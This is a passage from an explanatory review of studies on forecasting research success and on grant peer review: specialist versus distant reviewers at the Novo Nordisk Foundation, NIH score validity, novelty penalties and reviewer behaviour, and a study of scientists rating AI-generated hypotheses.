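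One misplaced version could account for the gap between 0.95 and 0.83. There were only 15 versions to rank, so putting one of them eight places too high or too low lowers the correlation by about 0.13. The academics' pooled forecast did badly misjudge one version, which offered a very low rate of pay. The safest conclusion is that the online workers ranked the versions as well as the academics, not better.

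Like the consumers who judged Quirky's products, the online workers had the advantage of knowing the people concerned. They came from the same website as the people in the experiment, and some had just done the key-pressing task themselves. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they could rank experiments on a subject they had never come across.

Researchers can also identify good forecasters when the results are already known. DellaVigna and Pope used the accuracy of some of a person's forecasts, along with signs of effort and confidence, to predict how well that person would do on the rest. The fifth of undergraduates and PhD students this method selected were 15% more accurate than the academics, and it also found online workers who were as accurate as the academics. A funder could test potential judges in the same way, but this would help only if people who are good at predicting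 the results of finished studies are also good at judging proposals.

### How finished studies differ from untried proposals

Forecasts of a finished study's result are much easier to score than judgments of proposals, because researchers can check each forecast as soon as they collect it. Proposed projects may take years to produce a result, and rejected ones may never produce one.

The forecasts may also be easier to make than judgments of proposals. The people predicting the key-pressing scores knew exactly what the experimenters had done and had three results to guide them, and the versions they were comparing differed by little more than a paragraph. Someone judging a proposal has to guess whether the team will finish, whether its method will work and how valuable the result will be. DellaVigna and Pope warn that experts could have a larger advantage in settings that involve detailed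 knowledge of subjects such as pricing or health insurance.

Even experts do much worse when the question is closer to the one a funder faces. Marcoci and colleagues describe 22 tests of whether an established theory would hold in a new setting, a more open question than whether a repeated study will give the same result. Experts predicted only half of the results correctly, both in surveys and when they traded bets.

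In one respect, though, predicting replications is harder than judging proposals. All 27 findings that the public judged were prominent published results, so journals had already removed most of the hopeless ideas. The participants were also most accurate about the findings that seemed most implausible to them. The same people might therefore be better at picking out the worst proposals in an unscreened pile than their 59% accuracy suggests, at least on topics such as how people behave, where everyday experience helps. Everyday experience would not help them much in deciding whether bacterial DNA can trigger Alzheimer's disease.

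## Novo Nordisk Foundation grants: reviewers close to the topic and far from it

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) tests whether scientists who know a topic well are better at predicting which projects on it will succeed. It uses 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder that mainly supports medical and life-science research. The foundation gave the three researchers, who were based in Milan, the proposals along with each reviewer's name and score.

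The foundation's staff sent each proposal to about three members of a committee of 5 to 12 scientists. Each reviewer gave a single score before the committee met, so the scores do not reflect the discussion. About 17% of the proposals won funding. The 72 reviewers were all established scientists whom the staff considered competent in the area, so the non-experts here are scientists from neighbouring fields, not members of the public.

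Specialists should have the advantage, since a scientist from a neighbouring field may recognise that a method would work but not know whether other laboratories have a better one.

### Measuring how close a reviewer is to a proposal

Franzoni and colleagues collected the titles and abstracts of everything each reviewer had published before scoring a proposal. They then ran these texts, and the proposal's title and summary, through SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. It turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar content get similar vectors. If u is the reviewer's vector and v the proposal's, their cosine similarity is

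(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which means multiplying the matching numbers, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In this sample it ran from 0.29 to 0.96.

The same reviewer can be close to one proposal and far from another. The table shows the similarity between one endocrinologist and four proposals, and how each similarity ranks among all reviewer-proposal pairs.

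| Subject of the proposal | Similarity | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronal activity in brain disorders | 0.41 | 1st |
| Treatment of chemotherapy-resistant bowel cancer | 0.78 | 50th |
| How gut microbes affect metabolism | 0.83 | 75th |
| Treatment of pre-diabetes in obese patients | 0.93 | 99th |

Franzoni and colleagues counted a reviewer as a specialist on a proposal if the pair was in the closest quarter (0.829 or above). Their statistical models compare each reviewer's scores with that reviewer's other scores, so a reviewer who is always strict, or who works in a field with many citations, does not distort the comparison.

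### Projects that never happened

For each grant, Franzoni and colleagues counted the publications that acknowledged it and the citations to those publications up to the end of 2023, which gave even the latest grants at least five years to produce results. They also used the field citation ratio, which is a publication's citations divided by the average for its field and year, and the Altmetric score, which measures attention from sources such as the news, social media and policy reports.

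Only 2,495 of the 16,636 evaluations were of proposals that won funding, and comparing scores with results among those alone would be misleading. A proposal with a very poor score from one reviewer rarely wins, and when it does, the other reviewers or the committee probably saw merits that the score doesn't reflect. Among funded projects, those that non-specialists had scored worst produced about one and a half times as many publications as those they had scored best.

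Franzoni and colleagues dealt with this problem using a two-stage method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. The first stage uses all the proposals, funded and rejected, to estimate each one's chance of winning from its score, the competition in its funding call, the size of the request and facts about the applicant. The second stage uses only the funded projects to relate scores to results, but adds a correction for how surprising it was that each project won. The correction is

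φ(z) / Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the estimated chance of winning and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. A project that had a 10% chance gets a correction of about 1.8, and one that had a 90% chance gets about 0.2. In the results, larger corrections went with better outcomes, so projects that won against the odds did have hidden strengths.

The first stage also needs a variable that affects a proposal's chance of winning but is unrelated to the quality of the research. Franzoni and colleagues used the number of proposals the reviewer had to score that month, which ranged from 1 to 189. This choice is reasonable but imperfect, because workloads rise when a call attracts many applicants, and popular research areas may also attract more citations. In a simpler analysis without the correction, specialists' scores also predicted results better than other reviewers' scores did.

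### Whose scores forecast the results

The foundation's scores ran from 1 (excellent) to 5 or 6 (poor), and Franzoni and colleagues sorted them into fifths, with 1 again the best. The table gives the estimated change in the logarithm of each outcome when a reviewer's score moves to the next worse fifth, with the equivalent percentage change in brackets.

| Outcome | All reviewers | Non-specialists | Specialists |
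|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | −0.029 (−3%) | −0.019 (−2%) | −0.202 (−18%) |
| Citations | −0.116 (−11%) | −0.083 (−8%) | −0.625 (−46%) |
| Field citation ratio | −0.063 (−6%) | −0.039 (−4%) | −0.435 (−35%) |
| Altmetric score | −0.083 (−8%) | −0.061 (−6%) | −0.435 (−35%) |

The paper gives a larger effect for specialists, such as 63% fewer citations, because it reads the logarithms directly as percentages.

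Across all reviewers, scores were only weakly related to citations and had no detectable relationship with the other three outcomes. Specialists' scores predicted all four outcomes, while non-specialists' scores predicted none. The margin of error for non-specialists is small enough to rule out a relationship with citations anywhere near as strong as the specialists'.

Reviewers at a moderate distance from the topic also seem to have had some ability to forecast citations. When Franzoni and colleagues split the pairs into four groups by closeness, a score one fifth worse was associated with 51% fewer citations in the closest group, 20% and 26% fewer in the two middle groups, and no change in the most distant group.

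Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions than other reviewers, but their scores predicted results no better, and if anything slightly worse. Committees also gave extra weight to specialists, whose scores moved the estimated chance of funding about a fifth more than other reviewers' scores did. This extra weight had some justification, since knowing the topic did help reviewers predict results.

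### Better forecasts with larger errors

Franzoni and colleagues then measured how far each score was from the result. They sorted the funded projects into fifths by outcome and counted the steps between a project's fifth and the fifth its reviewer had given it. Specialists did worse by this measure. For citations, their scores were off by 1.92 steps on average, compared with 1.65 for non-specialists.

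A reviewer can be better at putting projects in order and still miss by more, as in this invented example of five projects.

| Project | Actual result (1 is best) | Specialist's score | Non-specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The specialist's scores are off by 1.2 steps on average and the non-specialist's by only 1.0. But the specialist's scores correlate with the results at 0.71, and the non-specialist's at exactly zero. A funder with money for four projects would correctly reject E on the specialist's advice, but would reject D and fund E on the non-specialist's.

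The specialist in the example is right about the bad project and too generous to three of the others. Franzoni and colleagues report the same pattern. Among reviewers who gave the worst score, specialists missed the project's citation rank by 0.83 steps and non-specialists by 2.10. Among those who gave the best score, specialists missed by 2.20 steps and non-specialists by 1.97.

The evidence that specialists' low scores were accurate is thin, because a low score from a specialist usually meant rejection. Specialists gave funded projects only 14 scores in the bottom two fifths, compared with 219 from non-specialists, so a few unusual projects could greatly change the specialists' figure.

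The errors for high scores are also hard to interpret, because reviewers scored each proposal against all applicants, while its results were ranked only against those of other winners. A reviewer who could foresee every result perfectly would put all the winners in the top fifth, because fewer than a fifth of proposals won. The winners' results would be spread evenly over the five fifths, so this reviewer would miss by 2.0 steps on average. A reviewer who gave every proposal a 3 would miss by only 1.2.

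There is better evidence that specialists were too generous. They put 22% of proposals in the top fifth, compared with 17% for non-specialists. In the raw averages, the projects specialists put in the top fifth earned about 32% fewer citations than those non-specialists put there, and 26% fewer relative to their field. Specialists could still tell good proposals from very good ones, as projects they put in the top fifth earned about twice as many citations as projects they put in the second fifth.

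When a committee compares scores from different reviewers, this generosity gives an advantage to proposals that happen to reach a specialist. Franzoni and colleagues found that such proposals were more likely to win. Correcting each reviewer's scores for general leniency would not solve this, because the same person is more generous to proposals close to their own topic. A funder would also have to adjust for that closeness.

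### Why specialists might overrate projects

Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may overestimate how much their own area matters, or favour proposals that match their existing beliefs. Yusuf similarly argues that in fields with competing schools of thought, a score may depend heavily on whether the proposal fits the reviewer's views. Specialists may also knowingly promote weak projects in their own area to bring it money and attention. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

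Franzoni and colleagues tested whether specialists prefer novel projects, which might fail more often. They found no such preference in the later proposals, whose reference lists allowed them to measure novelty. They also doubt that fondness for one's own field is the cause, because it should have raised specialists' low scores as well as their high ones.

Reviewers are not always generous towards their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* mentions an experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own work. In a 2017 study of the NIH, the economist Danielle Li found that panels whose members knew the applicants' research were better at recognising strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Denmark, so funders should be cautious about a rule of trusting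 specialists only when they reject a proposal.

### What could be wrong with the comparison

The foundation's staff chose the reviewers for their knowledge, not at random. A committee is likely to include specialists in mainstream topics, and the results of mainstream projects may be easier to predict. The specialists' advantage could therefore come partly from receiving more predictable proposals. Comparing each reviewer only with themselves reduces this problem, but the proposals close to a reviewer's own work may still be more mainstream than the distant ones.

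The effective sample is also smaller than the 2,495 evaluations of funded proposals, because they cover only about 1,000 projects and each project's result is counted two or three times. Only 72 people wrote the scores, and all of them worked for one foundation.

Citations are an imperfect measure of a project's worth. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that scientists often cite papers to persuade readers, and that papers with striking results attract more citations than equally relevant papers with small effects. This may favour specialists, who know what excites their colleagues and so may be forecasting what the field will cite rather than what will prove true or useful. The Altmetric score is a partial check because it covers attention outside science, but it correlated with citations at 0.89, so it adds little independent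 evidence.

### Earlier studies of panel scores

Most studies before this one covered only funded projects and had only the panel's combined score, and their results look contradictory. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that Danthi and colleagues (2014) followed 1,492 heart-research grants from one NIH institute and found no steady relationship between panel ranking and any measure of citations. In a later study of 6,873 grants from the same institute, the panel ranked a grant that led to a paper in the top tenth by citations above one that did not 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

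Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 NIH grants and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their *Science* paper appears in full in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, and lower is better. Among grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, those that scored one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) received 19.6% fewer citations.

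Reviewers might achieve this just by rewarding famous applicants, whose work would be cited anyway. Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, which reduced the figure to 15.2%. Adding their qualifications, earlier grants and institutions left it at 14.8%. The reviewers seem to have noticed something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. The relationship was stronger for the most successful papers, as worse scores went with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. But better scores did not go with fewer papers at the bottom, so the reviewers showed no skill in screening out weak work among the funded projects.

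Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the differences in citations. A random grant from the more cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less cited half 54% of the time. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly stood out from the rest, and 17% of grants with a perfect score of 0 received no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% and let a lottery choose among them.

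The two analyses agree more than they seem to. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so 15% is about 43. But the standard deviation was 574, because a few grants received thousands. Dividing 43 by 574 gives a correlation of about 0.08, close to the 0.09 from Fang and colleagues. A correlation this small is still of some use to a funder choosing among thousands of grants, but applicants who narrowly miss out have good reason to think they were unlucky.

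Even the results for the top-scored grants do not settle whether reviewers have insight. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that well-known scientists may get both excellent scores and more citations than less-known scientists would for the same work. Li and Agha's controls address this objection, but only for the kinds of fame that appear in the records.

### Adjusting for the missing proposals

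Range restriction makes these correlations look weaker than they would be across all proposals. In an example from Lindner and Nakamura, scores on a test for choosing trainee pilots correlated at 0.64 with completing the training, but at only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13% of candidates. Funded NIH grants also cover a narrow range of scores, since 97% of those funded in 2007 and 2008 scored 30 or better.

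A standard formula can undo the effect if the relationship between scores and results is a straight line. Let r be the correlation among funded projects and u the spread of their scores divided by the spread across all applications. The correlation across all applications is then

(r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

The scores of Li and Agha's funded grants had a standard deviation of 10.2, compared with 28.9 for percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so u is 0.35. With r at 0.09, the estimated correlation across all applications is about 0.25. Starting from the narrower group that Fang and colleagues studied gives about 0.4. These estimates are rough and probably too high, because the formula assumes that scores are equally informative across the whole range, while they seem to be most informative at the very top.

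Lindner and Nakamura describe two further problems with studying only funded projects, and the formula corrects neither. NIH staff chose about 15% of the funded projects over proposals with better scores. Staff also negotiated changes to weaker proposals before funding them, so the project carried out was often better than the one the reviewers had scored.

Studying proposals that fell below the usual funding line avoids part of the difficulty. Extra money from the US government's 2009 stimulus programme allowed the NIH's heart institute to fund 165 grants that it would otherwise have rejected. Wang reports that these grants earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants that had met the usual standard. This suggests that the panels' ranking was of little use for judging which proposals near the line deserved the money.

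Wang's own study ranked 10,625 papers that a computer science conference had rejected, to see which ones it should have accepted if it had had a few more places. Conferences in this field often publish their reviews, and authors usually publish rejected papers elsewhere, so outcomes can be tracked for both accepted and rejected papers. The rejected papers with the highest average scores later received more citations than papers chosen at random, while those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer received about as many as the random ones. This is evidence against letting one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel, although Wang could not tell whether the enthusiasts were specialists, and reviewers had more to go on with finished papers than they would with proposals.

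The Danish study suggests a reason why panel scores predict results so weakly. If specialists can foresee results to some extent and distant reviewers can't, averaging their scores equally mixes a useful score with several that are mostly noise. None of the NIH studies had individual scores, so they couldn't test this.

### An experiment with random assignment

Testing whether closeness to the topic causes better forecasts requires assigning reviewers at random. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered such an experiment in December 2025. The reviewers are scientists who publish in biomedicine and for whom there is at least one proposal close to their work and one further away. Each scientist is randomly assigned one of the two kinds and predicts the project's publications, citations, media and policy mentions,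 clinical collaborations and inventions. The researchers then compare the predictions with what happened.

The plan was for at least 490 predictions and ideally twice as many. With 490, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in error of 0.1, a little over a third of a standard deviation, so it might miss a modest advantage for specialists.

The specialists may well show no advantage. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, note that research on forecasting in general has found little or no benefit from knowing the topic. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied forecasts of the results of 100 social-science projects and found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in the relevant field did not help and more confident people were less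 accurate.

The experiment will also compare different-sized crowds of close and distant reviewers. Franzoni measures a crowd's benefit as its members' average error minus the error of their average prediction. If a project ends up in the third fifth and three reviewers predict 1, 2 and 5, their errors average 1.67. Their average prediction, 2.67, is off by only 0.33, so the benefit is 1.33. If all three predict 1, each is off by 2 and so is their average, so the benefit is zero.

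This comparison matters because pooling scores could reveal a faint signal in distant reviewers' noisy judgments, but it would not remove the specialists' generosity, because they share that error. A mixed panel might forecast better than either group alone. Franzoni and Stanaj planned to finish collecting predictions in mid-March 2026 but do not appear to have published the results yet.

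## A medical-school grant experiment: how judges treat novelty

Reviewers impose a novelty penalty when they score a proposal lower because it departs from existing work. Scientists often complain about this penalty, but it is hard to demonstrate because novel proposals may differ from familiar ones in many other ways, including quality.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for a penalty on novelty by redesigning a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on a disease of the endocrine (hormone) system and received 150 proposals, each by one researcher and about six pages long. The 12 winners got $2,500 each, and their ideas shaped a later $1 million call for proposals.

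The evaluators were 142 members of the school's faculty, with an average of 101 publications. About a third had published on the disease, a third had a co-author who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who wrote them or how others had scored them. This produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal.

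### Measuring novelty and distance

The US National Library of Medicine labels medical articles with subject terms from a fixed list of about 26,000. Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian to label the proposals the same way. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together on an article in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles.

Suppose a proposal has four terms: type 1 diabetes, insulin, sleep, and viruses that infect bacteria. These make six pairs. If no article has combined the viruses with sleep or with insulin, two pairs are new, and the proposal's novelty is 2/6, or 0.33. Real proposals had about 12 terms, which make 66 pairs. Their average novelty was 0.16, and the highest was 0.47.

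This measures unusual combinations, which are only one kind of novelty. A new theory of why insulin-producing cells die might need only familiar terms and so score zero. A combination may also be new because nobody has seen any reason to try it.

The researchers measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject terms with those of the evaluator's publications. They used cosine similarity, as in the Novo Nordisk study, and ranked all the evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

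### How large the penalty is

*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, gives the best-known estimate. Raising a proposal's novelty by one standard deviation lowered its score by 0.24 points, which would move it down 6.8 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points.

The published version does not repeat that figure. Its estimate is about three times as large, with a gap of 2.67 points between the least and most novel proposals, or about 0.8 points per standard deviation. But a straight line describes the relationship poorly. Scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth.

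The larger estimate is fragile. It comes from 689 of the 2,130 pairs, or about 49 proposals at 14 evaluators each. It also depends on adjusting for the proposal's topics, length and references, and for the author's publication record. Without any adjustments, the gap is 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments strengthen their case. If novel proposals scored badly because they were weaker in other ways, adjusting for those weaknesses should have shrunk the penalty, but it generally grew. This is a fair point, but with so few proposals and a separate adjustment for each of many topics, little variation is left for estimating the effect of novelty.

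The working paper's estimate is probably the safer one because it uses all 150 proposals and fewer adjustments, but its margin of error is too narrow. The margin is about what one would get if the 2,130 scores were independent, but novelty varies only between the 150 proposals. The proposals' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.44, so a rough margin based on 150 observations is 0.23 points either way. With that margin, the penalty per standard deviation of novelty could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a point.

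### Lower scores from closer evaluators

The evidence on distance is stronger, because near and distant evaluators scored the same proposals. Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored them 0.37 points higher than those who had. The difference between the closest and most distant evaluators was about one point.

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations for the two patterns. The first was that evaluators acted out of self-interest, holding back rivals, particularly those whose new approaches could make the evaluators' own work obsolete. If so, evaluators should have been hardest on novel proposals close to their own field, but the researchers found no sign of this. Scores also didn't drop suddenly for the closest proposals, as they might if evaluators were targeting direct competitors. Senior and junior evaluators behaved alike.

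The test involving novel proposals close to the evaluator's own work is weak, though. Its margin of error is about 2.1 points either way, nearly as large as the novelty penalty, so it could have missed a substantial amount of rivalry. The consistency across evaluators is better evidence against rivalry. If the effect of distance followed a bell curve across evaluators, the published figures imply that fewer than 1% of them favoured work near their own. Rivalry would probably have affected evaluators less evenly, since not everybody has a rival among 15 random proposals.

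The second explanation is that distant evaluators know less and so guess more. If so, their scores should have been more scattered, but they were not. Scores for the most novel proposals were also no more scattered than the rest.

Boudreau and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that evaluators have a limited understanding of what they are judging. Specialists notice flaws that outsiders miss, so they give lower scores. Nobody is a specialist in a truly new combination, so evaluators judge it by rules that fit older work and misread it. This would explain both patterns, but the experiment did not observe anyone misreading a proposal. They also accept that novel proposals may be worse on average. Evaluators rated feasibility separately, and in the working paper their doubts about it accounted for 23% of the penalty for novelty.

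Even if novel work is worse on average, a funder looking for breakthroughs might still want it. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of familiar projects has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while novel projects average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A novel project is then about three times as likely to be worth more than 2 (7.1% against 2.3%). A reviewer who scores the average correctly will mark novel projects down, and a funder who follows those scores will lose many of its best results.

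Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by the score of the one evaluator whose expertise was closest to each proposal. This moved proposals by an average of 31.8 places from their rank by the mean score of all evaluators. They suggest that specialists discern more, particularly among the best proposals. But a single score is noisy. If its reliability is between 0.2 and 0.25, using one evaluator picked at random would also move proposals by about 34 places. The experiment did not follow the projects, so it can't show which ranking was better.

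### Why specialists were harsh in Boston and generous in Denmark

At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, specialists were more generous than other reviewers to proposals close to their own work. The medical-school experiment found the opposite, and several differences in design could explain the conflicting results.

The foundation's staff chose its reviewers, so specialists there may have received stronger proposals. The medical school assigned reviewers at random, which rules that out in its experiment. Stronger proposals can't be the whole explanation, however, because the Danish specialists' favourites later earned fewer citations than other reviewers' did.

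The medical-school evaluators also had little to gain from giving a high score, because they worked alone on anonymous ideas competing for small prizes. A foundation committee decides on full grants, and its members may want the money to go to their own area. Boudreau and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Danielle Li's finding that applicants were more likely to win NIH grants if committee members had cited their work. Unlike the medical-school evaluators, NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together.

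The length of the proposals may also matter. Specialists are the most likely to ask the technical questions that a six-page sketch leaves open, but they may be the best at appreciating the answers in a full application. A funder could test this by giving the same specialists short versions of some proposals and full versions of others.

If specialists are sometimes harsher and sometimes more generous, a funder can't apply a standard correction. But it can at least treat all proposals alike by asking the same mix of close and distant reviewers to score each one.

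### Whether other reviewers penalise novelty

In *Evaluating novelty* (2017), Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues used almost the same measure at a multinational engineering firm. They studied 556 research proposals from employees. Panels of senior colleagues could fund each proposal fully, partly or not at all. A pair of keywords counted as new if it had never appeared in the firm's directory of staff expertise, so a proposal could be new to the firm but not to the world.

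Funding rose with novelty up to a value of 0.256 and then fell, and 39% of the proposals lay beyond that peak. If n is novelty, the published estimates give this relationship for the share of the requested money that a proposal received:

2.21n − 4.31n²

compared with a proposal that has no novelty at all. At the peak the gain is 0.28, or 28 percentage points. At n = 0.38, which only a tenth of proposals exceeded, it is still 0.22. These figures overstate the real differences somewhat, because no proposal can receive less than nothing or more than it asked for. Even so, the panels penalised high novelty only in comparison with moderate novelty, and very novel proposals did better than entirely conventional ones. When panels had more to read, they were less favourable to novelty.

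Applicants with novel track records have also fared worse at other funders. A study of early European Research Council grants found that applicants with highly novel past research were less likely to win, according to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back “high risk” proposals*. In Sinergia, a Swiss scheme for collaborative projects, teams were at no disadvantage if fewer than a third of their members were novel researchers, but teams with a larger share fared worse, the study's researchers wrote in Research Professional News. Novel researchers were still about 15% more likely to apply than eligible scientists in general. These studies measured the novelty of applicants' earlier work, and someone with an unusual record can submit a conventional proposal.

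The NIH, by contrast, was more likely to renew grants for novel research, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025). Their paper, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, covers 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015. But the NIH was less likely to renew grants for risky research on all four of the paper's measures of risk, which are based on publications from the first grant period.

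| What counted as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Publications that disrupted earlier work | 11.1 points lower |
| Results that were either great successes or failures | 9.5 points lower |
| A move away from the scientist's previous work | 6.9 points lower |
| A topic far from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points lower |

About 45% of grants won renewal, so these differences are large. However, renewal panels can see what a scientist achieved with the first grant, and may be declining to fund failed projects again. Among renewed grants, patents later cited the riskier ones more often, which suggests that panels reject too many risky projects. The sample also contains only projects that had won a first grant, so reviewers may already have rejected many novel proposals.

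Together, these studies give little evidence that reviewers dislike novelty in general. Reviewers seem comfortable with moderate novelty, and they most clearly penalize proposals that are extremely novel or have a high chance of failure.

### How reviewers respond to risk

A proposal's novelty and its risk can vary independently. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, used the experiment with 605 reviewers described earlier to study risk, meaning weaknesses in the approach or the investigator. The invented summaries described the proposals' innovation in the same way whether or not the proposals had these weaknesses.

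The reviewers nevertheless gave innovation much less weight when a proposal had faults. For the flawless summary, each one-point worsening in the innovation score multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.2. When the approach was doubtful, the multiplier was about 0.9, so the innovation score had almost no influence. The approach score strongly influenced the overall score in both cases. A novel idea with an uncertain method would therefore get little credit for its novelty, even from reviewers who recognised it.

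Gallo and Schmaling expected reviewers who tolerate risk to be more forgiving. They measured risk tolerance with a personality questionnaire on openness to experience, but the results did not predict overall scores. The questionnaire may be a poor measure of how someone treats risk in a grant application. If it is a reasonable measure, a funder can't reduce the penalty by recruiting risk-tolerant reviewers.

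*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) argues that funders who rank proposals by average score will tend to reject novel ones, because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. The medical-school evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so any penalty in that competition came from generally lower scores.

### Seeing other reviewers' scores

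Reviewers who can see one another's scores might correct their own mistakes or copy other reviewers' mistakes. Two field experiments at a US research university tested this in real grant competitions, with 369 evaluators from seven universities scoring 97 projects. After evaluators scored a project, the researchers showed them other reviewers' scores, varying whether these were higher or lower than the evaluator's own, and let them revise their scores.

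Judges were more likely to lower their scores after seeing low scores from others than to raise them after seeing high ones. Their written reasons suggest this was because low scores led them to look for weaknesses, while neutral or high scores led them to mention strengths and their confidence in their own judgement. It made no measurable difference whether the other scores came from people with similar expertise.

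When reviewers see each other's scores, one strong critic can lower a proposal's average further. Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 8, 8 and 3, an average of 6.3. If the first two each lower their score by a point after seeing the 3, and the third reviewer's score stays the same, the average falls to 5.7. Extremely novel proposals would be affected most if they attract more harsh scores, as the medical-school results suggest. A funder can avoid this effect by collecting scores privately.

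### Whether non-experts treat novelty differently

The medical-school experiment included scientists from other fields but no members of the public. These scientists appeared to penalise novelty about as much as specialists did, though the comparison is imprecise.

Comparing penalties may be misleading, however, because a judge has to recognise that a proposal is novel before liking or disliking it. Let w be how much a judge's impression of novelty rises when a proposal's real novelty rises by one unit. Let t be how much the judge's score changes when that impression rises by one unit. The effect of the judge's taste for novelty is then

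w × t

Suppose a specialist recognises novelty well (w = 0.8) and slightly dislikes it (t = −0.3). The effect is 0.8 × −0.3 = −0.24. For a member of the public who loves novelty (t = 0.5) but hardly recognises it (w = 0.1), the effect is 0.05. The second judge looks almost neutral, and replacing specialists with such people would remove the penalty without helping the funder to find new ideas. A judge can also mark a proposal down because it is confusing, without having any view on its novelty.

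The medical-school evaluators never rated how novel the proposals seemed, so the experiment cannot separate w from t. A funder could separate them by asking evaluators to rate novelty separately and comparing those ratings with a measure based on subject terms.

Two experiments by the psychologists Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo (2012) suggest that disliking creativity can make people worse at recognising creative ideas. In the first, they made some participants feel uncertain, then used a reaction-time test to measure how readily people linked creativity with good or bad things. The uncertain participants showed a bias against creativity compared with practicality, even though people generally say they value creative ideas. In the second, participants with a stronger bias were worse at recognising a creative idea, a running shoe that used nanotechnology to keep the foot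 cool. This is modest evidence about research proposals, because the participants were judging a consumer product and psychologists have often failed to replicate studies that shift people's attitudes with subtle cues.

How well judges recognise good new ideas may depend on the kind of experience they have. Justin Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how well new acts would do with audiences, then compared their forecasts with the reactions of 13,248 audience members. Performers who created acts forecast the success of other people's novel acts better than circus managers did, but they were no better than managers at forecasting the success of their own. A follow-up lab experiment suggested that creators do better because, unlike managers, they practise coming up with ideas as well as judging them. If the same holds in science, working researchers from a neighbouring field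 may judge novel proposals better than administrators who know the topic.

The circus audiences were the market, like the consumers who rated Quirky's ideas, so a novel act was good if they enjoyed it. Quirky's consumers tended to prefer ideas that resembled many others, while the public in the car manufacturer's contests favoured ideas that departed from the company's strategy. Both groups could picture themselves using the result. Members of the public may be unable to tell whether a proposal about an unfamiliar protein is new, so their liking for novelty would have little effect on their scores.

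## AI judges against thousands of scientists

A language model is trained on far more of the scientific literature than any one person could read, so an AI judge might recognise new ideas that members of the public can't. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with scientists. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them), mostly in biology and medicine. An AI model summarised each paper's background and research question. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the summary alone, without seeing the paper's own.

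The researchers invited 112,101 of the authors to judge the results, and 6,749 took part. Each received five AI-written hypotheses about the question in their own paper and scored them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue the idea. After a comprehension test and the removal of careless answers, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 authors remained.

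Few people could know more about these questions than the authors, but their ratings are an imperfect standard. They knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their scores. Only 6% of the invited scientists took part, although they resembled the others in age, output and citations. A hypothesis is also much shorter than a research proposal and leaves out the method and the team.

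### What the scientists wanted to pursue

Bao and colleagues compared ratings given by the same scientist. A hypothesis that scored one point higher on probability scored 0.31 points higher on willingness to pursue. The corresponding increase was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

The scientists were slightly keener on the more novel of two equally probable ideas, so they did not penalise novelty itself. But at these rates, a point of novelty makes up for only about 0.4 points of probability, so a novel hypothesis will lose to a familiar one if its novelty makes it seem even moderately less likely to be true. Scientists were also keener on hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more feasible and probable but less novel.

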